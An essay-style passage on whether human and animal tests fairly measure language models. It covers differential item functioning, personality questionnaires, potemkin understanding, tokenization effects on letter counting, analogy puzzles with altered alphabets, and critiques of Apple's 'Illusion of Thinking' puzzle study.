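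The draft of *Position* reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, got every answer right when the chain was short. With seven animal names in order of size, it scored 97%. It could have answered some of those questions from what it knew about animals, so the researchers also tested it with random strings of letters, and it scored 92%. When they reversed the order of the animals, so that the prompt described small animals as bigger than large ones, it scored 78%.

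The researchers then gave GPT-4o a version of the task that psychologists use with animals. They arranged seven unrelated words in a hidden order and showed the model neighbouring pairs. It picked one word from each pair, and they told it whether it was correct. It learned each pair within three to five trials. After 60 training trials, they showed it new pairs, such as the second word and the sixth. They left out the first and last words, because one had always been correct and the other always wrong. GPT-4o scored 40%, roughly what guessing would give.

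Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences. The first set of scores does show that irrelevant content affected its performance, but the final result has another possible explanation. Having a correct word in each pair doesn't imply that the words form an order. For example, rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. A careful reasoner who had learned only which word was correct in each pair might see no basis for choosing between two words that had never been paired.

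An animal may pass this task without reasoning. In a five-item version, the second item has appeared beside one that always earned a reward, and the fourth beside one that never did. If each item takes on some of its neighbour's value, an animal will prefer the second to the fourth without working out any order. Colin Allen (2006) describes a long dispute over whether such choices reflect reasoning or conditioning. Researchers using the same trial-based task could therefore overestimate a pigeon's reasoning and underestimate a language model's.

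*CheeseBench* (2026) uses published rodent experiments to test language models. It gives the models no task instructions, only a numerical reward for what they do. A model therefore can't rely on a description of the problem, and its position resembles that of a rat in a maze. But a model normally learns its task through language, so identical conditions may put it at a disadvantage, much as the flat string put the gibbon at a disadvantage. The draft by Rane and colleagues recommends that testers "meet the organism where it is", which for a language model could mean explaining the task.

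### When a failure should count

After any failure, somebody can propose another accommodation. Perhaps Nim needed better teachers, or Kandula's mother a different platform. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner went further in *Cumulative Record*, writing that when an organism fails a typical problem-solving test, we can conclude only that the experimenter "has not constructed an adequate succession of performances." On this view, the test measures the experimenter's ability. This is a useful warning, but if experimenters applied it to every failure, no result could show that a candidate lacked an ability.

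A more workable standard is for testers to deal with the obstacles they have a specific reason to suspect, and to add a control task that makes the same demands except for the ability being tested. If the candidate passes the control but still fails the main task, testers should treat the failure as a lack of competence. Anyone who disagrees should then name another obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Beck's objection met this requirement because he identified the gibbon's hand as the obstacle, and raising the string changed the result.

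Kim's networks meet the standard for failure fairly well. They could tell whether shapes touched, so they could process the drawings and give one of two answers, but they still couldn't learn "same". GPT-4o's 40% doesn't meet the standard yet. The model learned the neighbouring pairs, so the feedback and the format were not the obstacle, but it may have failed because it wasn't told that the words had an order. A tester could tell it that there is an order, without revealing it, and run the trials again. If the model still guessed, there would be much stronger evidence that it couldn't combine the pairs.

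An accommodation must also leave the candidate to do the task itself. Hans's questioners unknowingly gave him the answers. Teaching can be a less obvious problem, because it may give the candidate an ability it lacked. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images in which texture was no longer a reliable guide, and those networks classified the picture as a cat. Firestone counts this training as fair alignment of the task. The result shows that networks of this type can learn to use shape, but the original network had not. Nim's years of teaching belonged in the test because the question was whether a chimpanzee could learn a language. An evaluator who wants to know what a finished model can do now should not count an ability that the model acquires only through retraining.

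Even a well-supported finding of failure applies only to the candidate and conditions tested. However many times Kandula's mother failed, her results could not show that elephants are unable to solve the problem, and Kandula's successes showed that an elephant can. An experimenter who had stopped after Kandula's sixth session would have recorded that all three elephants had failed.

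## When the same score means different things

Beck raised the strings because he had reason to suspect that the gibbon's hands were the problem. But a benchmark may have thousands of questions, too many for anyone to inspect each one for obstacles that hinder only machines or only people. Exam designers have a similar problem with different groups of people, and they have a precise definition of a fair question and statistical methods for finding unfair ones.

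### Equal ability, unequal chances

A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have equal chances on each question, whatever their group. The psychometrician William Meredith published a version of this definition in 1993, F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability), where X is a test-taker's response and F describes how probable each possible response is. The groups may still differ in ability, and so in their average scores. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, gives the example of a mathematics problem written in demanding prose, which is unfair because it puts a student who is still learning the language at a disadvantage against a native speaker who is no better at mathematics.

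For questions with a right answer, psychometricians often describe the chance of success, P, with an *item response curve*:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty − *d*)))

Ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale, exp is the exponential function, and *d* is any extra difficulty the question has for only one group. When *d* is zero, a candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance approaches 100% as ability increases. Psychometricians call a difference such as *d* *differential item functioning*, and test designers routinely check for it. For instance, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) tested a new physics test for constant shifts of this kind by gender and race, and found no statistically significant ones.

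Suppose a person and a machine both have an ability of 1, and both answer many questions of difficulty 0. The person's *d* is 0. The machine's *d* is 2 on questions of one kind, perhaps because they include a diagram, and −2 on questions of another kind, perhaps because the machine has seen many similar ones.

| Candidate and questions | *d* | Chance of success | Ability inferred by ignoring *d* |
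|---|---|---|---|
| Person, either kind | 0 | 73% | 1 |
| Machine, first kind | 2 | 27% | −1 |
| Machine, second kind | −2 | 95% | 3 |

A person who scores 27% on these questions has an ability of −1. A tester who ignores *d* interprets the machine's 27% the same way, so she underrates the machine by 2. On the other questions she overrates it by 2. These errors don't cancel when a test contains equal numbers of both kinds of question. Compared with a person of the same ability, the machine scores 22 percentage points higher on one half of the test and 46 lower on the other, so it scores 61% overall and looks less able than that person.

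### Why the scores can't reveal the shift

A machine that scores 73% on this test might have an ability of 1 and no extra difficulty (*d*), an ability of 3 and an extra difficulty of 2 on every question, or an ability of −1 and an advantage of 2. The formula contains only ability minus *d*, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the predicted score.

Results for each question help only partly. Suppose people get 73% on two kinds of question, while the machine gets 27% on the first and 95% on the second. The tester can work out that the first kind is 4 units harder for the machine than the second, but not how to divide those 4 units between the two kinds. The results fit an ability of 1 with shifts of 2 and −2, an ability of −1 with shifts of 0 and −4, or an ability of 3 with shifts of 4 and 0. The machine could therefore be a weak candidate favored by the second kind of question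 or a strong one hindered by the first.

Testers usually work around this by choosing *anchor items*, questions they assume are equally hard for both groups, and measuring the other questions against them. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) mentions newer methods that don't need anchors chosen in advance, but these also rely on assumptions, typically that most questions have no shift. That is plausible when comparing boys and girls on a chemistry test, but much less so when comparing people and language models.

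To get the information missing from the scores, the tester could replace the diagrams in the first kind of question with equivalent descriptions. If the diagrams were no obstacle, the machine should still score 27%. If they accounted for a shift of 2, its score should rise to 73%, and if they accounted for a shift of 4, to 95%. She would also have to check that people still scored 73%, in case the descriptions had made the questions easier for everyone.

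### Students and chatbots on a chemistry test

Zeinfeld and colleagues looked for differential item functioning between people and language models. They took a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and gave it 20 times to each of six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The average scores were similar, at 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but the two groups differed widely on some questions. On one question, 48% of the students and 98% of the chatbot responses were right, while on another, 66% of the students and 24% of the chatbot responses were.

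To separate such gaps from differences in overall ability, the researchers matched students with chatbot responses that had similar scores on the rest of the test. They then checked whether the matched candidates were equally likely to answer the remaining question correctly. One statistical method flagged ten of the 22 questions, four of them easier for the chatbots and six harder. Another flagged 17. The researchers repeated the analysis with random samples of students in place of the chatbots to see which questions the methods would flag by mistake.

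The score used for matching is suspect because it is based largely on questions flagged as working differently for the two groups. The 120 chatbot responses came from only six systems, and the researchers supplied the test as a PDF file and asked for a list of final answers, which may explain some of the gaps. The study is good evidence that similar total scores can hide large differences, but weaker evidence about which group any single question favours.

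Shifts as large as those in the worked example are plausible. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results on the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, 48% of the questions shifted significantly in difficulty, and the average shift was 1.14 units. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the figures were 32% and 1.50. If translation alone can change the difficulty of questions this much, giving them to a different kind of mind could plausibly change it as much.

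Designers of human exams often remove questions that show a large shift. This is risky when comparing machines with people, because removing every question on which they differ would leave a test on which they look alike, and some of the removed questions might have revealed a real difference in chemistry ability.

### Tests calibrated on people

A personality questionnaire depends on its population even more than an exam does. Its designers try out statements on a sample of people and keep the ones whose answers vary together as their theory predicts. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a 2025 position paper accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that a score loses its meaning outside the population the test was developed for. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot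 arm, which may show a number, though nobody would take a reading of zero to mean the robot had died.

They suggest that the questions may relate to the trait differently in a machine, or that the machine may not have the trait at all. Average scores can hide both problems. On a common questionnaire for the "Big Five" personality traits, people rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are reversed, so that agreement lowers the score. A program that always chose 4 would get 4 for each ordinary statement and 2 for each reversed one. With equal numbers of each, its average would be 3, which is within the range of human averages in one large sample (2.89 to 3.66). A program that ignored the questions would seem to have a normal human personality. Real models show a milder version of this. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier study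 by members of the same group, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

Sühr and colleagues therefore look at how closely the answers follow the trait they are meant to measure. The statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" should indicate open-mindedness. Its *loading* on that trait, a measure of how strongly the two vary together, was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 when the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times. Squaring the loading gives the share of variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which is 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

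The comparison is weaker than it looks because it is between 470 people and one model. People's answers vary because some people are more open-minded than others, whereas GPT-4's varied only by chance. If one woman took the questionnaire 100 times, her answers would vary mostly because of moods and slips, and they might not show the usual human pattern either, even though she has a personality. The researchers also had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied, as one might expect of an individual with settled views. They accept that treating a model as a population is debatable.

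But other evidence supports them. The 2023 study also failed to find invariance when it gave models different personas to create variety. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires don't validly measure similar traits in both. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) found that none of six models reproduced the four styles of humour that a humour questionnaire distinguishes.

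The paper's title is a call to stop using human tests, but the paper objects only to using them "without empirical validation". It allows that a score could be meaningful if researchers first showed that the trait exists in language models and how the questions relate to it. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a case that comes close. Researchers inferred models' values from free text instead of questionnaire answers, and largely recovered the circular arrangement that Shalom Schwartz's theory predicts for human values. Since they replaced the questionnaire, this shows at most that the theory can apply to models. Tests designed for machines need validating too. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves on such a test did not match their behaviour.

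The evidence about personality tests also doesn't fully apply to exams. No answer to "I am inventive" is correct, so the score means little apart from the trait. But if a machine answers 90% of a set of addition problems correctly, the tester knows how well it did on those problems, even if without invariance she can't compare its mathematical ability with a person's.

### When all the scores rise together

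When people who do well on one test also do well on others, psychologists often take this as a sign of a shared ability. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose designers cite its agreement with other benchmarks as evidence that it measures general intelligence. The researchers reply that all the scores might be rising with the models' size and the amount of their training data.

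In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns found signs of this in results from a public leaderboard. Factor analysis, the standard psychological method for finding a few abilities behind many scores, produced one dominant factor, which seemed to reflect mostly the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a trained network. A rough human parallel is a group of children aged five to fifteen, whose arithmetic and vocabulary rise together because older children are better at both. A teacher looking for a child with a gift for arithmetic would therefore compare children of the same age.

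Kearns's *structured capabilities model* makes a similar allowance. It uses a language model's size to predict its underlying abilities, then uses those abilities to predict its benchmark scores, with room for measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the method fitted the results better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than a method based on scaling laws (rules that predict performance from size). This gives researchers better grounds for saying that two language models differ in reasoning. But the analysis includes no people, so it can't show that the "reasoning" it finds is the same ability that a test measures in people.

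We can't safely assume invariance among language models either. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a ten-point improvement adds about 176 correct answers in law but about 30 in chemistry. A developer can raise a model's total considerably by training it on legal questions, and as Sühr and colleagues point out, it would be absurd to call this a gain in general intelligence.

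### Potemkin understanding

No exam asks every question about its subject. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a few questions are enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake with every haiku, so one good question will reveal the misunderstanding.

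"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, and writes *f\** for the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which every mistaken human interpretation gives at least one wrong answer. A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore understand the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers them all correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f\**. The name refers to Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

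Suppose people made only two mistakes about haiku: thinking the middle line has eight syllables, or thinking any three-line poem counts. An examiner could then test them with one question, whether a certain poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Anyone making either mistake would say yes and fail, but a machine that said no to every poem would pass.

The paper's abstract claims that exams are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Its formal result is weaker: exams are valid *if* the possible misunderstandings are the same. Models could misunderstand haiku in ways no person would, and the exam would still work as long as each misunderstanding led to at least one wrong answer. Adding a real haiku to the exam would catch the machine that always says no. Examiners therefore need to learn how machines go wrong, whether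 or not people go wrong in the same ways.

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use that concept to judge examples, produce new ones and edit incomplete ones. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a verse that followed it, and then recognised that the verse didn't rhyme.

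The overall potemkin rates were 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The researchers doubled the error rate for judging examples to make guessing score 1, so the 0.55 means the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

In a second procedure, a model that had answered an MMLU question correctly wrote related questions, then wrote both correct and slightly wrong answers to them and graded each one. The rate was 0.62, again doubled, so its grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model might also approve its own mistakes. But they count every unexpected grade as a misunderstanding, even if it comes from a slip like the student's dropped carry in 47 times 86.

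One objection to the researchers' main experiment is that reciting a definition isn't enough to show understanding in people either, since a student may know the quadratic formula by heart and be unable to use it. The researchers therefore also required models to judge some examples correctly, and found that this only modestly improved the results on later questions. Their standard was strict, though, because a model had to get ten further questions right. A candidate who is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row only about 60% of the time.

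The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't report how often people who could define the concepts could also use them, so the rates can't show how far the models' failures differ from those of human students. Some of the tasks, such as recognising psychological biases in posts from an online forum, might be hard for people too. The rhyme example is still striking, and the argument about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates, which in any case were measured on models from 2024 and early 2025.

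### Easy for people, hard for machines

An examiner who sees a student solve a hard equation will assume that the student can add. This assumption is based on what humans find difficult, and it fails for a machine if *d* varies enough from question to question. Variation in *d* changes which questions are hard, whereas greater ability improves a candidate's chances on every question.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They estimated each question's difficulty from how often people expected an average person to fail it. For addition, the number of carries was the best guide to difficulty.

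The models did worse on questions that people considered harder, but in most cases they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. The researchers describe models that could add numbers of 50 digits or more but failed on "Add 3913 and 92", though they sometimes got it right when it was written as "3913 + 92 =". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The study measured how difficult people expected the questions to be, and it left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, so its findings apply to an earlier generation of models.

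Flaws in the benchmarks also caused some apparent failures on easy questions. When *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions and wrong answer keys, most of the models' errors on many benchmarks disappeared, but almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

Later studies comparing how difficult questions are for people and machines give mixed results. In college algebra, Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, found that question statistics calculated from GPT-3.5's answers had a correlation above 0.8 with those calculated from students' answers. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested 18 models on reading, history and economics and found generally weaker agreement with people, though agreement was strongest in reading. Even when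 questions rank in the same order of difficulty for models and people, the difficulty values may differ. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a case in which the typical error was 1.90 units, on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

Some differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for language models seem to shrink as the models get larger. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven kinds of awkward sentence by difficulty, and larger models generally came closer to the human ranking. The main exception was "garden-path" sentences, which lead a reader to expect the wrong structure and were unusually hard for the models.

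The most recent result comes from *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles on which all three human attempts failed and 47% of those on which all three succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts failed. This doesn't necessarily mean that the puzzles hard for it differ from those hard for people, since a better solver would also solve many puzzles that people miss, even if the order of difficulty were the same.

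Puzzles that people solve and models don't are better evidence of a mismatch. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit spelling rules. About 83% of people found "loll" and 84% found "illicit", but the models missed each word 98% of the time. Both words contain a double consonant, and models receive text as tokens rather than letter by letter as people do.

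## Question and answer formats that hide an ability

A model that fails to find "illicit" in a spelling puzzle may not know the word, or may know it but have no easy way to tell which letters it contains. The score is the same in both cases. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They accept failure as evidence of incompetence, but hold that a better explanation can overturn that conclusion.

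One account describes three kinds of explanation for low scores that testers of language models tend to overlook. The most familiar is an auxiliary demand, such as an awkward answer format. On this account, something counts as a demand only if it lowers the score.

A *test-time computational bottleneck* is a limit on how much computing a model does before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it chooses a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With the same question and the same training, the model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks" after more rounds.

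In *mechanistic interference*, a network has learned a good method but another process interferes with it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found this in a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method while it still held memorised answers to its training sums, and those memorised answers caused errors on new sums until they faded. The researchers had to look inside the network to find the method, because no rewording of the question would have revealed it.

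### Which sentence is better?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models were right 57% of the time. They said "yes" to about 75% of the questions, so they did well on the grammatical sentences but no better than chance on the others. They also often changed their answer when asked about the same sentence again. People were far more accurate on the ungrammatical sentences.

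Asking a model for a judgment about language is called *metalinguistic prompting*. Hu and Levy (2023) pointed out in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that this tests both whether the model has learned a rule and whether it can report what the rule implies for a sentence in the prompt. An older method compares the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences, so the model doesn't have to report a judgment.

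A model can be tested on grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Both sentences begin with "Every child", so only the last two words affect the comparison. Suppose the model assigns "has" a 4% chance of coming next, "have" a 0.05% chance, and "studied" a 0.2% chance after either. Multiplying the chances gives 0.00008 for the first ending and 0.000001 for the second. The model finds the grammatical sentence 80 times as probable, so it passes without needing to know what "grammatical" means.

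Hu and Frank tested the same knowledge by prompting. They numbered the two sentences, asked which was more grammatically correct, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They did this with the sentences in both orders, because a model may be biased towards "1". Suppose a model gives "1" a 90% chance when the correct sentence comes first and an 80% chance when it comes second. Hu and Frank's scoring gives it half marks, since "1" is the more probable answer both times. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, combines the two orders before marking. The correct answers then get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the wrong ones 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the same model gets full marks, because its probabilities did favour the correct sentence, though less strongly than they favoured "1".

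In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues wrote a counterpart for each of Dentella's sentences and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every kind of sentence except those with one clause nested inside another, on which people had scored only 47%. The researchers also questioned part of the answer key, because 43% of people had accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella's team counted as ungrammatical.

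They then prompted the models again with the full instructions people had seen, including which letter to give for each answer. The two older models they retested still did little better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants, although Dentella's sentences were public by then and may have been in the newer models' training data.

Evelina Leivada and others objected that people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, so if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree that there is no clean cut-off, but argue that we shouldn't expect one, because a sentence's probability also depends on its message. For example, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical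 "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

Their results fit this account. The models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, their best measure ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Matched pairs are a sensible way to isolate grammar, but they are less demanding for a model than Dentella's test was for people.

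Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about prompting, warning that if critics can dismiss any test that works for humans as unsuitable for models, nobody can ever refute the claim that models have human-like language. This worry is fair, but Hu and Frank partly answered it by making a prediction that could have failed. If prompting adds a demand, the gap between the two methods should be widest in weak models and shrink in stronger ones, just as a confusing experiment troubles younger children most. Across 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the gap generally shrank. In two of the five model families, however, it stayed fairly flat, and those models did no better than chance when prompted, whatever their size.

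The gap has reversed in some newer models. Pasternak tested 17 open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on emphasis. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", then "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Small models did better when he compared the probabilities they gave to the sentences than when he asked them to choose. But Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, chose the better sentence 95.3% of the time when asked, well above its score on probabilities.

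Pasternak suggests that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable for a reason unrelated to which is better. He checked this by marking the emphasis with random symbols, as in "$:#book#:$", which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell further when he compared probabilities than when he prompted models to choose. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) similarly suggests that after a model is trained to follow instructions, the probability it assigns to a bare sentence may partly reflect a preference for the format of a conversation. Comparing probabilities therefore makes its own auxiliary demand. It is also often impossible with commercial models, because their developers don't release the probabilities.

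Prompting a model and measuring its probabilities may not test the same ability. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) reports accurate results from both methods, but no evidence that a model's answers to prompts draw on privileged access to its own probabilities. Pasternak loosely compares prompting to comprehension and probabilities to production. Dentella's result still shows that three models from 2022 and 2023 were poor at judging sentences on request, but they may have learned that "every child" takes "has".

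### How many r's in "strawberry"?

In 2024, users noticed that leading chatbots often counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. The same programs could write essays, but many people took the mistake as proof that the programs couldn't count to three.

The usual defence is that models receive tokens, not letters. One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and gives the model the numbers 496, 675 and 15717. Nobody could work out from the number 15717 that "berry" contains two r's, so a model can learn this only indirectly, for example from text that spells the word out. A person would have a similar problem counting the r's in a foreign word they had heard but never seen written.

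Models do pick up a good deal of spelling this way. Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald showed in 2022 that the internal representations of larger models contain considerable information about which letters are in a token. Lukas Edman and colleagues (2024) found that most of the models they tested could spell their tokens but did badly on tasks that required using the spelling, such as swapping two letters.

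Tokenization doesn't explain every mistake either. In *Why Do Large Language Models Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), Tairan Fu and colleagues found that errors depended mainly on how many times a letter occurred. Most models could usually recognise that a letter was there but failed when it appeared more than once, which looks like a problem with counting.

A tester can separate counting from spelling by writing the word as "s t r a w b e r r y", which gives the model roughly one token per letter. The model still has to count the letters, but it no longer has to recall the spelling. Xiang Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models counted much more accurately when each letter had its own token. Mistakes on the spaced-out word are better evidence of a counting problem than mistakes on the ordinary word.

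The reasoning models of 2026 rarely miscount the r's in "strawberry", because they can write the word out letter by letter before counting. The mistake can return when a tester demands an immediate answer. Whether that matters depends on what the test is for. Seeing the letters is an auxiliary demand in a test of counting, but a model that checks spelling needs to be able to do it.

### An alphabet in the wrong order

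Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests. One kind of test used strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? The natural answer is *pqrt*, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT models did well on letter-string puzzles because their training data contained so many similar ones. They kept the puzzles but changed the alphabet, either by shuffling some of its letters or by replacing letters with symbols. Overall, people solved about 75% of the puzzles, while each of the three GPT models solved fewer than half. Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people did about as well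 with the changed alphabets as with the normal one, while the models did substantially worse with the changed ones.

Webb's team replied that the new alphabets added a counting task. Suppose the alphabet begins *t, g, m, a, r, k, p, d*. If *tgm* changes to *tgr*, what does *ark* change to? The last letter moves two places, from *m* past *a* to *r*, so the answer is *ard*. The normal alphabet appears in order many times in a model's training data. With the new one, the model has to find *k* in an unfamiliar list and count two places on, and models of that period counted badly. When the team let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people.

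People have to count too, but they can glance back at the list and put a finger on the *k*. Millière and Rathkopf therefore think the need to count may hold a model back while hardly affecting a person. Lewis and Mitchell had a partial answer to this. They had also asked the models which letter came next in the altered alphabets, and the models usually got it right. But finding the next letter is easier than moving two places, and much easier than moving two places in the middle of another problem.

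The code result makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to poor analogical reasoning, since GPT-4 still had to work out what the program should do. But trouble with counting can't explain all of Lewis and Mitchell's findings. They also altered other tests from the original study, including analogies between short stories, which require no counting through an alphabet. In most cases, people's performance again held up better than the models'.

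The answer format also mattered. Hu and Frank gave smaller open models Webb's number puzzles and found that they often preferred the right answer from a list even when they would not have written it themselves. The gap mostly narrowed in larger models.

All these scores are for models from 2020 to 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 report "Claude Opus 5" gives that model a score of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a different set of analogy puzzles that uses coloured grids. That result doesn't establish why GPT-3 failed with a shuffled alphabet, but we can't judge current models by GPT-3's failure.

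### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

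One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs.

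Apple required a complete list of moves, and Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | no |

Even at two tokens per move, a list of the moves for 15 discs would exceed the limit, so a model's failure to write one is not evidence about its reasoning. But the models' accuracy was already at or near zero by ten discs, where the list would have used about a sixth of the limit.

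The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, appeared within days and listed Alex Lawsen and "C. Opus" (Anthropic's model Claude Opus) as authors. It made the point about output limits, but it overestimated the tokens required and so put the limit at seven or eight discs, close to where the models had failed. It also reported that models did very well when asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, though he thought some of its criticisms of Apple's study were sound.

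One of those criticisms was that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, several actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. For larger groups, Apple used a boat that held three people. The reply claimed that six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that size.

The puzzle has no solution with six pairs and a boat for three, and this can be checked by hand. Wherever there are agents, every actor present needs their own, so actors can't outnumber agents. If both banks have agents, this must hold on both, which is possible only if each bank has equal numbers of actors and agents. With six pairs, the first crossing that leaves agents on both banks carries at most three agents, so at least three stay behind. To keep the numbers equal, the boat can then bring back only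 one agent and one actor, which puts at least four agents on the starting bank. (Three agents could return together, but that undoes the progress.) The next crossing can again take only one of each, and the boat must come back again. So whenever the boat is at the starting bank, at least four agents are waiting there, too many to leave in a boat for three. With five pairs, the number waiting can fall to three, and the puzzle has a solution.

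Apple's scores for six or more pairs therefore don't measure the models' ability. The scores for three pairs are still valid, because that puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed that puzzle but solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The number of moves can't explain the difference, but familiarity might, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

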